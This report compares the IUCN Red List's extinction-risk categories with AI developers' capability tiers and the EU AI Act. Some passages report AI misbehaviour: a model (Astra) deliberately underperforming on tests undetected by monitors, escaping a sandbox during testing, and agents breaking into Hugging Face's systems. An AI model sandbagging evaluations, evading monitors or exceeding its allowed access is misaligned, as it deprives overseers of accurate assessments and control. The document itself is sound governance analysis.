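# What AI Risk Tiers Can Learn from the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species

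## The Red List and AI risk tiers in outline

The IUCN Red List of Threatened Species is a global register that categorises species by their risk of extinction. Its publisher, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), is a membership organisation of governments and conservation groups. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) counts 172,620 species on the list as of 2025. Of these, 48,646 were threatened, meaning they were in one of the three high-risk categories. The IUCN began listing species by extinction risk in the early 1960s and has used its current numerical criteria for assigning categories since 2001.

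Since 2023, AI developers and some regulators have set up similar schemes, which sort models into tiers by how dangerous their abilities are and attach safeguards to the higher tiers. These schemes are new, and their rules change often. The Red List has had three decades of use and criticism, so it is a reasonable place to look for problems that AI tiers have not yet faced. Conservation biologists and AI developers built their schemes separately, and the comparison between them is this report's own except where a source is named.

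### The Red List

The Red List has nine categories. From the gravest down, they are:

- **Extinct**: beyond reasonable doubt, no member of the species is still alive.
- **Extinct in the Wild**: the species survives only in captivity, in cultivation or far outside its natural range.
- **Critically Endangered**: the risk of extinction in the wild is extremely high.
- **Endangered**: the risk is very high.
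- **Vulnerable**: the risk is high.
- **Near Threatened**: the species comes close to qualifying as Vulnerable or worse.
- **Least Concern**: assessors have looked at the species and it does not come close. Most common, widespread species are here.
- **Data Deficient**: assessors have looked, and know too little to place the species.
- **Not Evaluated**: nobody has yet assessed the species against the criteria.

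Species listed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered are considered threatened. A species listed as Data Deficient or Not Evaluated has not been placed on the scale of risk, and may be safe or nearly extinct.

An assessor (the person or body that applies the criteria to a case) places a species in a threatened category by comparing evidence about it, such as how fast its numbers have fallen or how small its range is, with fixed numerical thresholds. Most assessors belong to the IUCN's Species Survival Commission, a largely volunteer network with specialist groups for particular kinds of species, such as sharks or cacti. Others work for partner organisations. A reviewer who knows the criteria and did not write the assessment then checks it, and the IUCN's Red List staff check it again before publication.

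Red List assessments take a lot of work. BirdLife International, a conservation partnership, assesses all the world's birds, and IUCN reported in October 2025 that BirdLife had finished its eighth complete round. Thousands of experts had contributed over nine years, covering 11,185 species and finding 1,256 of them threatened.

The totals have grown a little since then. The Guardian's *Species’ ingenious survival strategies no match for human destruction* and Artensterben, a German website about extinction, both give 175,909 assessed species and 49,505 threatened ones after an update in 2026. That is 28% of assessed species, but it is not a reliable estimate for all species, because those assessed are not a random sample. According to Akçakaya and colleagues, plants make up about 45% of assessed species, vertebrates 38% and invertebrates 17%, and assessors have reached only a tiny fraction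 of the arthropods and fungi. Among birds, which have all been assessed, about one species in nine is threatened.

The Red List's forerunners, the Red Data Books, classified species by expert opinion rather than numerical criteria. An older definition called a species Endangered if it was unlikely to survive should the causes of its decline continue, and two competent biologists could disagree about that with no way to settle it. During the 1980s the Species Survival Commission came to want a more objective and consistent system, and in 1987 it appointed the biologist Georgina Mace to lead the work. The first proposal appeared in 1991. Hundreds of the Commission's members reviewed and tested it, and the IUCN's governing council adopted numerical criteria in 1994. Assessors applied them to every bird species that year, then to all mammals and to the world's threatened trees. Concern about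 how the criteria treated commercially fished marine species led to another review and a revised version in 2001. That version is still in force, and only the guidelines for applying it have changed since, sixteen times so far.

This history comes from Akçakaya and colleagues, nearly all of whom are members of the Commission that runs the assessments. They also respond to the Red List's critics in their article, so their praise for the system is best read with that in mind. This caution doesn't apply to the dates and counts, which rest on public records.

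### The AI schemes

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The policies resemble the Red List in their use of capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic matter most here, along with the European Union's AI Act.

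#### OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its first framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. (OpenAI calls these areas "Tracked Categories", a different sense of "category" from the Red List's.) Each area has two tiers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* briefly defines a High model as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI places a model separately in each area and gives it no overall grade.

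A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, on the reasoning that it could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, points out that the requirements for High differ by area. A High rating in biology and chemistry requires tighter security and, for outside release, protection against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only security. The commentary also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating.

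That gap began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra as the first model in the Critical tier. During testing, Astra had built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. When the company released the model on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed its safeguards, including stricter isolation,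 encryption of the saved model, monitoring of everything the model did, and an alignment test that it had to pass before internal use.

OpenAI makes decisions about tiers internally. An advisory group recommends, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

The framework may soon change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised to "evolve" it to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September with early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs, and said that a framework to codify them was in progress. A full revision does not seem to have appeared by late November. The posts listed under OpenAI's *Safety* between 7 October and 9 November include none, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the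 safety document for its November models, keeps the same three areas. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the larger of those models, GPT-6.2 Astra, is Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is rated the same except in self-improvement, where it is below High.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also has two kinds of capability level. The main one, the Critical Capability Level, is an ability at which a model could pose severe risk unless the developer adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves these levels for the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April and adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework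 v3.1*, these trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but before the model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The same version raises the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups.

According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party digest, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before a model's broad release. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The April text is the framework's fourth version in 23 months, based on the dates on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page.

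The word "critical" can confuse newcomers because it means different things in OpenAI's Critical level, DeepMind's Critical Capability Level and the Red List's Critically Endangered category. There is no conversion table between the two companies' levels, and a model that one company would call Critical might not reach the other's threshold.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this type in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts eleven companies that followed. Of these policies, Anthropic's original design most resembled a ladder of categories. It described capability thresholds, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, and paired them with AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards numbered like laboratory biosafety levels. If a model crossed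 a threshold, the company had to put the matching safeguards in place. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the announcement of the policy's third version, calls these "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Anthropic had worked out the second and third levels in detail.

Anthropic has since moved its AI Safety Levels to an appendix of notes. The body of the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), in force since 8 July, covers recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety goals, and Risk Reports. A Risk Report is a reasoned account of danger and safeguards, whereas an AI Safety Level is a named class. Anyone comparing Anthropic's scheme with the Red List has to say which version they mean. GovAI wrote of the February overhaul that, on balance, a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will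 not carry out, though it thought the net effect would depend on how Anthropic used the new rules and how competitors reacted.

The new arrangement strengthens the provisions for outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect members of the company's board, to request external review of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve the company's choice of reviewers.

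#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mainly sorts uses of AI into risk tiers. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as social scoring. The next tier covers high-risk uses, for example in hiring, credit or education, which carry duties on documentation, data quality and human oversight. Chatbots and synthetic media carry disclosure duties, and most other uses carry no new duties. The same model can therefore fall into several tiers, depending on the product built around it.

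A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models and defines a class of those with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model does not belong in the class. The Commission may also add models below the threshold. Developers in this class have to test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Of all the thresholds in the AI schemes described here, this one looks most like a Red List criterion, since anyone with the figures can check it. But it measures training computation, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

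Companies have responded with separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for the four systemic risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models singles out: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI therefore runs two tier systems whose areas only partly overlap.

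| Scheme | What it sorts | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUCN Red List | Species, by risk of extinction | Expert assessors, then independent reviewers and IUCN staff | Nothing automatic; governments, treaty bodies and donors draw on the category |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Models, separately in three areas | OpenAI's leadership, on an internal group's advice | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
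| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Models, by area of risk | An internal governance body | Tracked level: early assessment and mitigation. Critical level: the strictest governance and safeguards |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Models; since 2026 mainly through Risk Reports | Anthropic; its trust can request external review | At first, the safeguards of the matching AI Safety Level; now a reasoned report and, in some cases, outside review |
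| EU AI Act, risk classes | Uses of AI systems | The provider applies the law; authorities can overrule it | From prohibition, through detailed duties, to no new duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | General-purpose models | Presumption by training computation; the Commission can designate | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |

### How species and models differ

The Red List measures the risk to a species, whereas AI tiers measure the risk that a model poses to people and institutions. The Red List's threat categories all refer to extinction, which is a single event with a single definition. "Severe harm" from a model could mean a pandemic or a crippled power grid, and whether either happens depends on who gets access to the model, what they intend and how well the targets defend themselves. An assessor can therefore know a great deal about a model's abilities and still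 know little about the probability of harm.

A model is also harder to define than a species. Taxonomists disagree about where one species ends and the next begins, but AI assessors have the further problem that the same underlying model can be more or less dangerous depending on its safeguards and the software around it. OpenAI described Astra's Critical abilities as those it has "with the right tools and access", and reported its benchmark scores for a special-access version, not the one ordinary users get.

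Unlike a species in a survey, an AI model can deliberately underperform when it is tested. When OpenAI released Astra, it disclosed that the model could do this without its monitors detecting it, in tests where the company had instructed it to. In other tests, Astra kept to its restrictions better than the model before it. Still, a low score from a capable model is weaker evidence than a low count from a careful survey, and the Red List offers no precedent for this problem.

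BirdLife, which assesses birds for the Red List, earns nothing by calling a species safe, whereas an AI developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests, chooses the tier and sells the product. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an advocacy group that wants a public registry of AI capabilities, criticized this arrangement: "“Critical” is OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI." In the same comment, it conceded that the company had been unusually open, disclosing even facts against its own interest.

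The Astra case is evidence against the crudest version of the worry. OpenAI placed its own model in the top tier, paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed parts of its release. But one case cannot show what a company would do under heavier commercial pressure or with more ambiguous test results, and outsiders know the evidence for this one mostly through OpenAI's own account. In November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI began to let in outside assessors from four organisations to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but its leadership still decides the tier.

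Conservationists have another advantage because they can learn from past extinctions. Australia alone has recorded more than 40 mammal extinctions in modern times, according to The Guardian, and the 2026 update added five marsupials (four kinds of mulgara and the little bettong). The record is slow to arrive, since nobody had seen any of those five for at least 60 years, but biologists can use it to check whether the criteria would have given warning. AI developers cannot do the same for catastrophes, because none of the kind that the top tiers describe has happened. They can only study smaller incidents. In 2026, for example, AI agents working on one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI built a new test from the episode. Developers can learn from such incidents how a safeguard fails, but not how often disasters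 happen, so they cannot use them to check whether a threshold is set at the right level.

The two fields also work on different timescales. The Red List measures decline over years or generations, and a bird's category can reasonably stand until the next assessment. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed Critical rating in 25 days, released the model two days later, and released its successor on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after that.

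## Deciding what the tiers measure and what follows from them

Anyone writing rules for assigning a category first has to decide what the category describes. Red List categories describe only extinction risk. Akçakaya and colleagues trace many complaints about the list to people who expected it to do more, such as rank which species to help first or measure how far a species has recovered.

Least Concern is especially easy to misread because it means only that there is little concern about extinction in the near future. A species can hold this rating after disappearing from large parts of its historical range, because the Red List measures decline over three generations and doesn't count earlier collapses. Such a species may still need a great deal of conservation work.

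### Risk and priority

The species at greatest risk isn't always the one that should get money first. Suppose a fund has to choose between two species (the numbers are invented). The first has a 50% chance of extinction, which ten million dollars would reduce to 45%. The second has a 10% chance, which one million dollars would reduce to 2%. Although the first species is in far more danger, each million dollars would reduce its risk by only half a percentage point, compared with eight points for the second. An assessor can judge extinction risk without knowing costs or chances of success, but the fund needs both to set priorities.

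In *Limits To The Use Of Threatened Species Lists* (2002), Possingham, Andelman and colleagues described how lists of threatened species had become tied to decisions like this one anyway. The lists were commonly used for four purposes: deciding which species get recovery money, planning nature reserves, restricting development and harvesting, and reporting on the state of the environment. Nobody had designed the lists for these purposes, and the paper argues that they work poorly for some of them as a result.

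A count of threatened species can rise because biologists have looked at more species, even if nothing in the wild has changed. *Are listed threatened plant species actually at risk?* (2002) points to turnover in Australia's lists of extinct plants as a sign that such lists may be too unreliable for reporting on the environment or dividing up scarce money. It also describes a feedback loop in which scientists' preferences shape the lists, and each new round of listing makes the bias worse. The criticism concerns lists of threatened plants in general and relies partly on Australian records, so it doesn't settle whether the Red List's numerical criteria are reliable.

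These uses have grown since 2002. Akçakaya and colleagues count more than 100 countries with national Red Lists, many of them based on IUCN's criteria. Governments use Red List data when they propose changes to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, and donors such as the Global Environment Facility use them in funding decisions. Akçakaya and colleagues treat this influence as a success, but repeat IUCN's rule that a category should never be the only basis for setting priorities. The ecologist David Keith co-wrote both the 2002 critique and the 2026 defence. The two are compatible, because a category can reasonably inform a decision about money or land as long as somebody also considers the other relevant factors.

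### Species that depend on protection

Some species are at low risk only because people protect them. The Red List's 1994 system gave these species a separate label, "conservation dependent", but the 2001 system dropped it and put such species in Near Threatened. According to the encyclopedia entry *IUCN Red List conservation dependent species*, 125 species still had the old label in the second Red List version of 2024, because nobody had reassessed them under the newer system.

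In 2022 IUCN stopped using this reason to list species as Near Threatened. It argued that a species in any category may depend on conservation. A Critically Endangered bird that survives on food put out by wardens is as dependent as a common one that needs a fenced reserve, but only the common one could be listed as Near Threatened because of that dependence. The practice also gave Near Threatened two meanings, so readers couldn't tell from the category alone whether a species nearly met the criteria for Vulnerable or would be in trouble if its protection ended.

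The change means that a species kept safe only by constant conservation work can now appear as Least Concern, and a funder might conclude that the work is finished. Disputes over species moved to lower categories often start from this worry. IUCN responded by rating recovery and dependence on conservation separately, in the Green Status of Species, which it launched in the summer of 2021 (Milner-Gulland, Nieto and colleagues, 2021).

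For a Green Status assessment, assessors divide a species' range into parts, including places where it used to live. They judge whether the species is present in each part, whether its population there is viable, and whether it still plays its normal ecological role. Together these judgements show how close the species is to full recovery. IUCN's guidelines for the Green Status then have assessors compare scenarios to estimate four more things:

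- **Conservation legacy**: how much better off the species is now than it would be without past conservation.
- **Conservation dependence**: how much worse off it would become if current conservation stopped.
- **Conservation gain**: how much it should improve in the near future if conservation continues.
- **Recovery potential**: how much it could recover in the long run.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without conservation, so these estimates are less certain than a count of living animals. That is another reason to keep them out of the extinction category, where a weak guess could change a rating otherwise based on evidence about the species today.

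The Iberian lynx is rated Vulnerable on the Red List and Largely Depleted in its first Green Status assessment, published in 2024, according to IUCN's *What's New* page. Vulnerable means the lynx still faces a high risk of extinction, and Largely Depleted means it is far from full recovery. It could remain Largely Depleted long after its extinction risk has fallen. As of 2026 IUCN is still extending the Green Status to more species, so many have only a Red List category.

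### Four things an AI tier can describe

Designers of an AI scheme face the same choice. A tier could describe a model's ability, the risk it poses before safeguards (inherent risk), the risk that remains after them (residual risk), or the safeguards themselves. These are easy to confuse, and Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level" has been used for more than one of them.

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, "AI Safety Level" (ASL) applied to both models and safeguards, so an "ASL-3 model" was one that needed "ASL-3 safeguards". In October 2024 the company restricted the term to safeguards and added another, "capability threshold", for the abilities that require them. Anthropic said it wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of to broad classes of model. A model may be strong in biology and weak at AI research, and a single level for the whole model would hide this.

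In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It said that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This objection to tiers is more basic than any dispute about where to draw a line. The Red List doesn't face it because extinction gives all species a common scale, whereas AI models' abilities in biology and in AI research may advance at different speeds.

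Since February 2026, Anthropic has used the term only for the safeguards it maintains on existing models. For more capable future models, it now describes what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument has to cover, replacing a list of required controls that it found "overly rigid". If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, for example, the developer should argue that neither using the model nor stealing it will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

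In 2023, "ASL-3" was therefore partly a judgement of how dangerous a model was, but by 2026 it described how Anthropic protects a model. It is as if "Endangered" had gradually come to mean a kind of nature reserve. Each change had a sensible reason, but anyone who assumes "ASL-3" means the same thing in an old document and a new one will be wrong.

Google DeepMind avoids this problem by assessing inherent risk and residual risk separately. It assesses inherent risk first, and tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that real users might add. If a model reaches one of the company's capability levels, staff develop safeguards and then assess the residual risk.

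The rules for accepting residual risk are less clear-cut. For misuse, Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried similar misuse, and what other companies' models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little danger. That may be true, but it means a model's assessed residual risk can fall without any change to the model or its safeguards. The inherent rating doesn't have this problem, so it is better for comparisons over time.

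Some capability levels also depend on how a model is used. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first level for AI research once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. The model must actually have had this effect, which depends on what the company does with it. Anthropic's equivalent table lists "capability or usage" thresholds, one of which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model that is already capable enough could cross this threshold because somebody gave it more permissions.

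### One model with and without its safeguards

Two invented cases show what difference the choice makes. In the first, a seabird nests on a dozen islands, where wardens keep out rats. Its population is large and stable, but if the wardens left, rats would return and the species would become threatened within a few decades. In the second, an AI developer has built a model that could give attackers serious help with large cyberattacks. The developer trains it to refuse such requests, monitors how people use it and checks who its customers are. Tests suggest that attackers rarely get past these safeguards.

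| What the rating describes | The seabird | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without protection | High, but the Red List category doesn't show it | At Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks |
| Risk with protection | Low: Least Concern on the Red List | Low enough for release, if the company accepts the safety case |
| The difference protection makes | High conservation dependence in the Green Status | No standard measure in the AI schemes described here |
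| The protection itself | Wardens and rat control | Refusal training, monitoring and customer checks, the kind of thing an AI Safety Level now describes |

The seabird's Red List category takes its protection into account, while Google DeepMind's capability level describes the model without safeguards. OpenAI's tiers also exclude safeguards, so Astra was still rated Critical when the company released it with safeguards in place. A designer who copied the Red List closely would rate models by residual risk, which would put a dangerous model with good safeguards in the lowest tier.

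Rating a model by its residual risk, which counts its safeguards, would be a mistake because those safeguards can fail much faster than the protection of a species. If the wardens who protect a seabird lose their funding, the bird declines over years, and assessors have time to notice and change its category. If somebody steals a model's weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model), the monitoring and customer checks stop working at once, and the thief may be able to train the refusals away. A residual rating would be out of date before anyone could revise it, but an inherent rating, which ignores safeguards, would still be correct, and the developer could use it to judge how serious the theft was.

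The history of Near Threatened suggests a second mistake to avoid, which is putting the well-guarded cyber model in a middle tier as a compromise. A moderately capable model with no safeguards would belong in the same tier, but the two need different responses. The well-guarded model needs people to keep its safeguards working, while the other may need nothing until its abilities grow. IUCN solved this problem by publishing two ratings, and an AI developer could do the same by giving each model's inherent and residual risk side by side. Anthropic's Risk Reports come close, since they have to discuss both whether a model has crossed a threshold and how much risk remains after safeguards.

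Even with both ratings, tiers alone don't determine which models should take priority. A Critical model in an isolated laboratory may need less urgent attention than a weaker one whose weights anyone can download.

### The incentive not to declare

Nothing happens automatically when a species is classified as Endangered. In most AI schemes, however, a higher tier brings obligations, and in Anthropic's original policy these could be severe. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

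According to GovAI, the first version had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version's clause was broader and covered any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pause as a firm promise, and GovAI faults the company for not correcting them.

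Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained why in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post in which he spoke for himself and not for the company. Part of his case is that the old policy made honest classification harder. The argument runs as follows:

1. The policy tied its highest thresholds to very demanding safeguards. People generally understood these to include protecting a model's weights from theft by state-backed attackers.
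2. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then unless the company paused, perhaps for years, or slowed down just as much in some other way.
3. To declare a threshold crossed would therefore have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down on its own, which could have been extremely damaging to it.
4. Karnofsky expected little public benefit in return. Competitors would carry on, and the evidence of danger would be too weak to persuade governments to act.
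5. When the evidence is that weak, whether a model has crossed the threshold is also a matter of judgement.
6. The people who make the judgement work for the company that would pay for it. They are under pressure to find that the model falls short, or that the safeguards are on track.

The argument depends on the evidence being ambiguous, since a decisive test would leave little room for judgment. Anthropic describes such a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in.

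Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He isn't a neutral witness, because he had argued for the change for about a year. But he is also an adviser to Anthropic, and admitting that its risk assessments were under commercial pressure doesn't flatter the company. His post supports the claim that the incentive existed, but it gives no example of a model that Anthropic placed too low because of it.

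Two of Anthropic's decisions fit the argument fairly well. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having confirmed that they were necessary, which was easier to do because they were feasible at reasonable cost. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. This is what step 5 would predict, but it is weak evidence of distortion, because crossing the threshold would have required a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

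### Whether a tier without consequences binds anyone

The obvious objection is that a tier with no consequences won't change what developers do. A developer that no longer has to pause can report a dangerous model honestly and then release it. GovAI makes a version of this objection, arguing that the pause commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously. GovAI doubts that a Risk Report would cause the same reaction if the company used it to call the risk unacceptable and then defend the release.

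Karnofsky himself provides some of the best evidence for this reply. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something very much like the old policy. Researchers worked on filters for dangerous requests largely because the policy put pressure on them. The filters also needed cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities, so without the policy the work might have been neglected.

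He answers that most of the pressure came from a public goal that the leadership backed. Staff knew that missing it would embarrass the company and count against them in performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training, and calls it an open question whether the new goals will work as well. He also doubts that any leading developer would pause for long because of a voluntary policy. If he is right, the old commitment put the pressure of a severe penalty on assessors without the benefit, since the company was unlikely to carry it out.

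The evidence so far suggests that consequences should be demanding but achievable. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it could meet the requirements. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though this meant a pause and a delay, which were burdensome but had a foreseeable end. Outsiders can't know which declarations a developer avoided, but these cases fit the view that a developer is most likely to avoid one when the consequence is so large that it can't see how it would meet it.

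This is most likely to happen in the highest tiers. If developers promise only what they can achieve, the safeguards for the most dangerous models will be limited to what is feasible, which may fall well short of what safety requires. Anthropic is open about this gap. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to reach that standard alone. It still commits to delaying such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either condition applies. It also remains free to pause in other circumstances.

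The Red List handles the problem by having assessors decide the category and leaving governments, treaty members and donors to decide what to do about it. An assessor who lists a frog as Endangered doesn't have to pay for its recovery or cancel a dam, so they have less reason to avoid the listing. The arrangement works only because others act on the result. Anthropic adopted half of this arrangement when it separated its risk findings from the duty to pause. The other half would need an outside body with the power to respond when a developer reports a dangerous model.

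Anthropic accepts the point in its policy. It says the best way to put the policy's recommendations into practice is probably governance by third parties, who would decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. GovAI replies that, if the company believes this, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

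## Writing criteria with numbers

To classify species by extinction risk alone, IUCN wrote five criteria, labelled A to E, for turning evidence about a species into a category. Each criterion has numerical thresholds for the three threatened categories. The table gives the main figures from the current standard, IUCN (2012). "Mature individuals" are those able to reproduce.

| Criterion | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
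|---|---|---|---|
| A. Population decline over 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | 80% or more | 50% or more | 30% or more |
| A1. The same, if the causes are reversible, understood and over | 90% or more | 70% or more | 50% or more |
| B. Small range: extent of occurrence (B1) | Under 100 km² | Under 5,000 km² | Under 20,000 km² |
| or area of occupancy (B2) | Under 10 km² | Under 500 km² | Under 2,000 km² |
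| plus two of: few locations or severe fragmentation; continuing decline; extreme fluctuations | 1 location | 5 or fewer | 10 or fewer |
| C. Small, declining population: mature individuals | Under 250 | Under 2,500 | Under 10,000 |
| with a continuing decline (C1) of at least | 25% in 3 years or one generation | 20% in 5 years or two generations | 10% in 10 years or three generations |
| D. Very small population: mature individuals | Under 50 | Under 250 | Under 1,000, or a very restricted range |
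| E. Modelled probability of extinction | 50% within 10 years or three generations | 20% within 20 years or five generations | 10% within 100 years |

Criterion A is for species that are declining fast, however many are left. Without it, an abundant species couldn't count as threatened until its numbers or range had shrunk to the thresholds in the other criteria. The decline can be in the past (A1 and A2), in the future (A3) or in a period that includes both (A4). A1 has higher thresholds because a decline is less alarming when it has stopped and its causes are understood and reversible. If any of those conditions is in doubt, the assessor uses A2.

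Criterion B has two measures of range. The extent of occurrence is the area inside the shortest boundary around all the places where a species lives, including unsuitable land in between. The area of occupancy is the part the species occupies, which assessors measure in two-by-two-kilometre squares. Many species have survived for a long time in tiny areas, so a species with a small range must also show two of the three other signs of risk to meet the criterion. A "location" is an area where a single event, such as an oil spill, could quickly affect every individual there, so the number of locations depends on the threat as well as on where the species lives.

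A species that doesn't meet C1 can still qualify under criterion C through C2, which accepts any continuing decline if the population also fluctuates extremely, consists only of small groups or lives almost entirely in one group. Criterion D requires no decline, because a population of 49 can die out by chance. Criterion E requires a quantitative model of the species' chance of extinction. Collen, Dulvy and colleagues (2016) showed in *Clarifying misconceptions of extinction risk assessment with the IUCN Red List* that assessors have seldom used it. Criterion B is the most widely used, according to Akçakaya and colleagues, because it doesn't require a population count.

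The criteria also differ in how good the evidence has to be. The guidelines for applying them, IUCN (2024), rank evidence from "observed" and "estimated" down through "inferred" to "suspected". An assessor can use a suspected decline for criterion A, for example one based on the loss of forest in a bird's range, but needs an estimated decline for C1. A species doesn't meet a criterion if the evidence is too weak, even when the number passes the threshold.

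### Three rules for applying the criteria

A species needs to meet only one criterion. This rule came out of two workshops in 1992, where specialists drafted separate criteria for higher vertebrates, lower vertebrates, invertebrates and plants. The drafts overlapped so much that a small group merged them into one set for all species. CITES's *Background to IUCN's system for classifying threatened species* (2000), a paper that IUCN prepared for the treaty's committees, describes the criteria as independent filters. A whale will never qualify under criterion B, however close it is to extinction, because each animal ranges too widely, but it can still qualify under A or C. IUCN found this hard to explain, and many users first thought the system must be flawed because they believed no single set of criteria could suit every species.

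A species that meets the criteria for more than one category is listed in the most serious one. Collen and colleagues compare this to emergency medicine, where doctors attend to a patient's worst symptom rather than averaging it with the healthy signs. If the Red List averaged its criteria, a species' large range could offset a collapse in its population.

However, every extra criterion adds another chance of a false alarm. In a hypothetical case where four criteria each wrongly flagged 5% of safe species, and the errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 19% of them. IUCN gives a version of this point as one reason assessors list more species under criteria A to D than under criterion E.

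The Red List also adjusts time periods to a species' generation length. It measures most declines under criterion A over three generations or ten years, whichever is longer, with a maximum of 100 years for future declines. Akçakaya and colleagues explain that habitat loss or hunting can reduce a long-lived species as quickly as a short-lived one, but the long-lived species takes much longer to recover.

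Scaling the time window to generation length can have a large effect. A songbird with a generation length of three years and a tortoise with one of 25 could both be declining by 3% a year. Three songbird generations last only nine years, so the ten-year minimum applies and the decline is 26%, too little for any threatened category under A2. If the tortoise has declined at the same rate for three generations, or 75 years, it has lost 90% of its population and is Critically Endangered. The longer window reveals the tortoise's danger, but it also requires an estimate of how many tortoises there were 75 years ago.

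### A worked example

A hypothetical species has a generation length of 8 years. Over the past 24 years, its population has fallen from 9,000 mature individuals to 4,000. The decline is continuing, and nobody has dealt with its cause.

1. Three generations is 24 years. This is longer than ten years, so the assessor measures the decline over 24 years.
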